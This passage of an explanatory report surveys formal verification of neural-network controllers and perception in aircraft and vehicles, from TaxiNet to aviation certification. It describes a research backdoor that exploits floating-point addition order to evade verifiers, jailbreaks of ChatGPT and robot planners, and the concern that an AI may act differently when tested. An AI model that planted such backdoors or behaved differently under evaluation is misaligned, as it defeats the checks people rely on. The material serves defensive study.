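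Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, turned this into an attack. They added neurons that compute such sums to a network that recognises handwritten digits, and used the results to switch its behaviour. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly with 64-bit numbers and 0.11% with 32-bit numbers. Another, running on a graphics processor, used the same weights throughout but got 0.11% right when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten at a time.

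They then ran eight well-known verifiers on the altered networks, in ten configurations. Every configuration caught the easiest of the backdoors that depend on the order of addition, but missed the hardest of these and the one that depends on the number format. The researchers proved that even a verifier that correctly bounds what the network would compute with exact arithmetic can miss values that a real computer produces.

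These networks were sabotaged, so the experiment doesn't show that honestly trained networks often go wrong in this way. The hardest backdoor never switched on in any of the environments the researchers tried. But the result matters to anyone who buys a network from a supplier, because a supplier could sabotage what it sells. Boeing simulated this kind of threat with the helicopter's camera. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already warned that a verifier offers no safety guarantee against malicious inputs or weights if it ignores rounding.

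Later work has mostly taken the problem seriously. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026), which cites Szász and colleagues, deals with guarantees for the computation as the machine performs it. The organisers of VNN-COMP ran into the same problem in 2025, when some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. In 2026 they used a fixed software version, which makes the results repeatable, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this can't settle borderline cases for every machine.

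The problem is easier to solve for a small controller than for a large network. Szász and colleagues note that bound propagation gives a valid guarantee if the computer always adds in the same order and the verifier uses that order and the same rounding rules. A flight computer that evaluates 300 neurons one after another on a single core can meet this condition. The compiler must also keep the order, as CompCert does because reordering could change the program's results. Alternatively, a network whose weights and sums are integers avoids floating point.

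### Controllers within reach in 2026

Engineers can now check a network like those in ACAS Xu, with about five physical inputs and a few hundred neurons, in minutes. Networks of this kind are suitable for functions such as cruise control, collision advisories and the stabilisation of a small drone. Published problems that cover the network and the vehicle together have up to 12 state variables, though the proofs described above involve six or fewer. A proof covers a few seconds from a narrow range of starting states, or unlimited time if it has a valid certificate.

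The number of state variables probably limits verification more than the number of neurons does. If a tool has to divide each variable's range into ten parts, six variables give a million boxes and twelve give a trillion. Describing an aircraft's position, velocity, orientation and rotation takes twelve variables, and a network that plans around twenty other road users has far more. Good tools slow this growth by not dividing every range evenly, but they can't eliminate it.

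Even where a proof is feasible, it may not be the simplest way to make the vehicle safe. For the braking car, the monitor described earlier gives the same guarantee with one line of arithmetic. Proving the network correct is more useful when there is no simple backup to switch to, or when frequent interventions would cause problems. In collision avoidance, for example, the safe response depends on where the intruder is, and a backup that could compute it would be nearly as complicated as the network.

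## What can be guaranteed when AI interprets the scene or plans the task?

The controllers in the previous section take distances and speeds as inputs. In most autonomous vehicles, perception software estimates these from cameras and other sensors. If it reports a gap of 60 m to a car travelling at 20 m/s when the real gap is 30 m, even a controller with a complete proof will accelerate. Some robots also use a language model to choose tasks, and it is just as hard to specify as perception software.

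A perception network can't be given an exact specification that it must report every pedestrian in view, because nobody can write a formula for a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Such a formula would largely remove the need for the network. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) gives the example of "all images with a car that is 5 meters ahead", which vary with the car's appearance, the weather and everything else on the road. Listing the images isn't possible either, because a greyscale picture of only 8 by 16 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take 256¹²⁸ forms, or about 10³⁰⁸.

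### Robustness and recognition

Engineers can state a weaker property, robustness to small changes. The network must give the same label to an image x₀ and to every image in which each pixel differs from x₀ by at most a small amount ε. The tools from the previous section can check this by bound propagation, and many of their benchmarks are robustness checks.

Robustness is useful against sensor noise and some deliberate attacks, but a robust network can still label images wrongly. A network that labels every image "empty road" is perfectly robust. If a network mistakes a particular pedestrian for a post, a robustness proof shows that it will make the same mistake in all nearly identical images. Fog, dusk or a different coat also changes an image far more than ε allows.

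Researchers have therefore tried to prove something about the vehicle instead, such as that an aircraft stays on the runway, which is easy to state in terms of its position. The hard part is then modelling how a position produces an image, or an estimate from the network.

### TaxiNet

The most studied example is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network for guiding an aircraft along a runway or taxiway. It uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline (p, in metres) and its heading error (θ, in degrees). A simple controller then sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ degrees. For example, an aircraft 5 m right of the centreline and pointing 10° to the right steers 8.1° to the left.

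Boeing required TaxiNet, a neural network for taxiing aircraft, to keep the aircraft within 1.5 m of the centreline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). Boeing gave researchers at Berkeley the network for that study but didn't tell them which images it had used for training. The researchers searched a flight simulator for conditions in which the aircraft strayed, and found some in which it left the runway. They removed several of the failures by retraining the network, but a search like this can't show that no failures remain.

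Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) attempted a proof in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. (This is Sydney Katz, not the Katz of Reluplex.) They replaced the camera with a second neural network that draws a runway image for any position p and heading θ. Two more inputs cover other variation, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. Joining this image generator to TaxiNet gives a single network with four inputs, which existing tools can handle. The researchers divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells, bounded the steering angle in each, and worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next.

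The researchers proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position on it, provided its heading error is reasonably small. The result was inconclusive for an aircraft near the edge and pointing outwards. They also proved that an aircraft that starts out pointing within 10° of straight ahead is close to the centre after 16 seconds and stays there.

These results apply only to images that the generator can produce. It learned from 10,000 simulator images of one 200-metre stretch of one runway, reduced to 8 by 16 pixels. To check what the generator had missed, the researchers measured how far each training image was from the nearest image it could produce. This check can't reveal anything that is also missing from the training images. The generator also produced faulty images near the limits of its two extra inputs, so the researchers narrowed those limits, which excluded the faulty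 images from the proof.

The proof also made the simplifying assumption that the controller acts once a second. At taxiing speed, the aircraft covers 5 m in that time, half the distance from the centreline to the edge. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* set out to remove this assumption.

*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) shows why the choice of images matters. In simulation, a similar vision network mistook another runway marking for the centreline and steered the aircraft off the runway. Its performance depended heavily on how far along the runway the aircraft started. An image generator trained on a stretch without such a marking would probably never produce one, so the safety proof would succeed but miss this failure.

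### From taxiing to emergency braking

Later work has made the analysis more precise and the images more realistic. Cai and colleagues combined several steps of motion into one large network, so that errors no longer built up at every step. The older method's estimate of where the aircraft could end up was 175% larger than theirs. They also analyzed a harder problem, in which a car must brake for a stationary obstacle seen by a camera, but left 38% of the cases undecided.

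In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) divided the car's possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. Using greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found a collision in each of the other 3,464. This took 1,043 hours on a high-end graphics processor. A cell fails if even one starting point in it leads to a collision, and in some cells the car may be too close to stop, whatever the network does.

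For colour images, they built a new generator with extra inputs that stand for physical conditions such as lighting. This makes the guarantee easier to interpret, because it covers a stated range of conditions rather than a range of numbers with no physical meaning. They have proved 4,677 cells safe and found collisions in 3,498. The remaining 1,825 are undecided, and most of those have not yet been analysed.

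They also compared three perception networks on the colour problem, with about ten hours of computing for each.

| Perception network | Weights | Cells proved safe | Average error in distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.38 m |
| Attention-based, small | 112,000 | 55 | 0.38 m |
| Attention-based, large | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.17 m |

The most accurate network was by far the hardest to verify. An engineer who chose the easiest one to verify would get a stronger formal guarantee, but for a car that perceives its surroundings less accurately.

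Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their generator on simulated frames, and they state that no formal guarantee connects it to a real camera. This is still the main gap five years after the first TaxiNet proof.

### Replacing the camera with a table of errors

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, avoided modelling images at all. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images and counted how often it confused one position or heading with another. These are their results for heading:

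| True heading | Read as left | Read as straight | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

They then replaced the camera and the network with these probabilities. A model checker can use them to calculate the chance that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns by more than 35°.

A hand calculation shows how individual misreadings combine into an accident. When the aircraft is on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, the network reads its heading as "left" 30.4% of the time, and the controller usually responds by steering right. Including errors in the position estimate, the chance of an unnecessary right turn is about 27%. After that turn, the chance of an immediate second right turn is about 3.7%, and in this model two in a row break the 35° limit. The aircraft therefore has about a 1% chance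 of breaking the limit within two steps. The model has only three headings, so this is not a forecast for a real aircraft.

The researchers also added a runtime check for patterns of activity inside the network that tend to accompany large errors. The check rejects about 18% of images, and the camera then takes another. The calculated chance of breaking the limit in two steps falls to about 0.4% with the error rates for the remaining images.

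This method works for a network of any size, since it needs only the network's answers. Its weakness is the data. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that their images are a representative, independent sample of what the aircraft will see, and that these conditions never change. Zeros in the table need care too. None of the 2,101 images of a left-heading aircraft was read as "right", but the true rate could still be as high as 0.14%. (When n trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.)

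A more cautious approach is to assume nothing about the network. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), the network's estimates can take any value, whatever the aircraft's true position. The analysis works backwards to find which estimates the controller can tolerate. This gives the perception team a precise requirement, but someone still has to show that the network meets it.

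### Guarantees with a stated probability

Conformal prediction is a popular way to attach an error margin to a network's answers without knowing how the network works. Suppose engineers have 999 test images with known positions and want a margin that is right 99% of the time. They run the network on them, sort the errors by size, and take the 990th smallest (0.99 × 1,000). If that error is 1.2 m, they add a margin of plus or minus 1.2 m to every future estimate. The true position then has at least a 99% chance of falling within the margin, provided the new image comes from the same source as the test images.

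*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applied this to a simulated taxiing aircraft. The network estimates which of 15 combinations of position and heading the aircraft is in, and conformal prediction turns that estimate into a set of plausible combinations. A filter allows an action only if it would be safe for every combination in the set. The set provides a safety margin, like the braking monitor's extra metre for sensor error, but this margin comes from data.

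The 99% is an average over all conditions. If 90% of images are taken in daylight and 10% at dusk, the margin could be right 99.9% of the time in daylight but only 91% at dusk. The 99% also applies to each image separately, so if a camera takes 10 images a second, the error would exceed the margin about once every 10 seconds.

Another option is to simulate many complete runs and count the failures. *SAVER* (2024) did this for TaxiNet with random noise added to every pixel. The aircraft started 5 m from the centreline and had 100 m in which to get within 1 m of it. To estimate the probability of success to within ε, with a chance β of being wrong, the method needs

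n ≥ ln(2/β) / (2ε²)

runs. For ε = 0.1 and β = 0.001, this comes to 381. The aircraft failed to meet the target of 90% success. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the network, but the cost rises quickly with precision, and an estimate to within 0.001 would take 3.8 million runs.

All these guarantees can fail when conditions change. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) try to measure how much the guarantees weaken. They build a model with a range for each error probability and prove a bound on the chance of failure. They then collect data in the new environment and calculate the probability that the new error rates fall within those ranges. If the proof guarantees 98% safety and there is a 95% chance that the model covers the new environment, the combined guarantee is at least 0.95 × 0.98, or about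 93%. In two small test problems, the method reliably detected that the environment had changed. But it needs data from the new environment first, so it can't help a car that drives into unexpected fog.

### One error in a million frames

These probabilities fall far short of what aviation regulators expect. Suppose a perception network makes a serious error in only one frame in a million, which would be extremely good. At 10 frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, it would make one about every 28 hours. For large airliners, regulators want catastrophic failures to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. If every serious error were catastrophic, the network would miss this target by a factor of about 36 million.

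Most errors wouldn't cause a crash. A car that loses sight of a pedestrian for a tenth of a second can usually recover, and designers can require several frames to agree. If each frame had a one-in-a-million chance of error, independent of the others, two errors in a row would occur once in a trillion pairs. But the same fog or misleading marking is still there in the next frame, so errors tend to occur together. Adding a second type of sensor helps more. But even if their failures were completely independent, two sensors that each fail once in a million frames would fail together 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ times an hour, which is 36 times the limit of 10⁻⁹.

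Testing isn't a practical way to show a failure rate below one in a billion hours, because by the 3/n rule it would take three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a century. Conventional flight software has the same problem, which is why DO-178C assigns it no failure rate and relies on evidence from its development. Much of that evidence concerns requirements, and a perception network has no complete set of requirements to check it against.

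### DARPA's programmes for learned components

DARPA has funded work on this problem since the late 2010s. Its Assured Autonomy programme paid for methods to assure the safety of vehicles with learned components, during design and in operation. DARPA (2020) said machine learning was "inherently unpredictable" and lacked the mathematical framework needed to guarantee correctness. Boeing and Berkeley's work on TaxiNet was part of the programme, and Collins Aerospace used the taxiing problem to try out runtime assurance.

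In 2022 DARPA started another programme, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR). It combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning, in which a program applies explicit rules to explicit facts. A network might classify an object as probably a truck, and the rules would reject that result if it placed the truck on a roof. DARPA hopes engineers can inspect and verify the rules even if they can't verify the network.

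DARPA doesn't seem to have published results from either programme comparable to HACMS's before-and-after attacks, so outsiders have to judge the programmes by individual studies. On that evidence, Assured Autonomy was better at finding and containing failures than at proving that perception works. In a more recent call, CLARA, DARPA continues in ANSR's direction by asking for systems that combine machine learning with automated reasoning, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*.

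### Robots that take instructions in plain language

Foundation models, large models trained on broad data, have made assurance harder. DARPA notes that engineers design existing autonomous systems for particular tasks and narrow operating conditions. A robot with a foundation model can accept an instruction such as "tidy up the loading bay" in a place it has never seen. Its designers can't list every task in advance, so they can't write a specification for each one.

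In October 2024, DARPA issued a call for ideas titled *Safe and Assured Foundation Robots for Open Environments (SAFRON)*. MeriTalk reports that selected researchers would receive up to $300,000 for a year-long study. This is exploratory funding, about 0.3% of what DARPA spent on HACMS. The call also invited proposals on the limits of assurance, so a convincing argument that some guarantee is impossible would count as a result.

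Plans are easier to check than images because a plan is a short list of steps with definite meanings. Suppose a robot must never enter a storeroom while a person is inside. Engineers can write this rule in temporal logic, and a program can check any plan against it before the robot moves. In 2025 Zachary Ravichandran and colleagues tested this idea with a system called RoboGuard. A language model that never sees the user's instructions turns general safety rules into temporal logic for the robot's current surroundings. A conventional algorithm then changes any plan that breaks the rules. In tests with prompts designed to make the robot misbehave, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans carried out from about 92% to under 3%.

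This is a large improvement, and the final check doesn't rely on the planner to produce safe plans. But a language model still translates the rules, and if it mistranslates one, the plan is correctly checked against the wrong rule. The check also relies on the robot's map, so the plan passes if perception has missed the person in the storeroom. SafePlan, a system that Ike Obi and colleagues presented the same year, provides weaker assurance because language models also judge whether a plan meets its conditions. In tests, it accepted about 90% fewer harmful requests than the systems it was compared with, but that result doesn't prove it is safe.

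### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of checking to AI in general, including systems more capable than people. Like ARIA's original gatekeeper plan, it needs a mathematical model of the AI system's surroundings (the world model), a safety specification, and a verifier that produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

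They argue mainly that testing can't provide enough confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users got around its safeguards within a day. A capable system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave differently. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory has since brought the rate below 0.4%.

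The TaxiNet proofs are a small example of the same design. The image generator and the equations of motion make up the world model, and staying on the runway is the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 (no world model) to level 5. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect is at level 1, while a level 4 model has been proven to be a simplification of the laws of physics.

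They also rank specifications from level 0 to level 7. At level 4, a logical formula might encode "never hit a pedestrian" but rely on a neural network to decide what counts as a pedestrian. The formula is exact, but the proof is only as reliable as that network.

Andrew Dickson's August 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, sets out the best-known objection. He argues that proofs are about symbols, which can only approximate the physical world. The dangers that worry people most, such as an engineered disease, involve bodies and societies that nobody can model in enough detail. Even with a perfect model, nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough to use it.

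Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this and offer three replies. One is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee over n steps still holds with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is correct, but the bound falls quickly as n grows. With an error probability of one in a million per step and ten steps a second, it falls to 96.5% after an hour. Someone also has to justify the value of ε, which is the same problem as showing that test images are representative.

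They also argue that if AI systems can plan reliably enough to be dangerous, then accurate models of the world must be possible. This is less convincing, because an AI system may need only one plan that works, while a verifier has to cover everything the system might do. The system's knowledge could also be in a form that people can't read or check.

Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. Dickson's objection doesn't refute this, and other work on the subject supports it. The braking proof, for example, was useful because it showed exactly which road conditions it depended on. But this is a weaker claim than "guaranteed" suggests. Listing the assumptions and checking them during operation is practical for a vehicle on a runway, but nobody has shown that the list would be short enough to check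 for an AI system that advises governments or designs drugs.

### What aviation regulators will accept

Manufacturers want machine learning in aircraft for tasks that conventional engineering can't readily handle, such as seeing in poor visibility, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025).

In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed its first detailed rules for trustworthy AI. EASA says they are meant to meet the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems while keeping aviation at its current level of safety. The proposal is a general framework, and Unmanned Airspace reports that a three-month consultation would follow and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA's earlier guidance, from March 2024, covered systems that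 assist people or work alongside them, not ones that replace the pilot.

The technical standard comes from a joint committee of two industry bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, which started in 2019. The standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, sets out how to develop aircraft systems that contain machine learning and gain approval for them. EUROCAE opened a draft for comment in August 2025. The committee had aimed to publish by the end of that year, but SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a new target of June 2026.

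The standard includes formal methods, which Darren Cofer of Collins helped explain in a EUROCAE (2025) video. For a network with a few physical inputs, like those in ACAS Xu, a proof could supply some of the evidence. For a camera network, most of the evidence will probably have to come from the quality of the training data, tests within stated operating conditions, and monitors that limit the damage from errors.

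Regulators are starting with the easier cases. A NASA report on the evidence needed for certification concentrates on networks that engineers train in advance and then freeze, so that the network in the aircraft is the one they tested. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, will come later, and EUROCAE lists a study of what the standard would need for it, with a target date of June 2027. In the United States, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.
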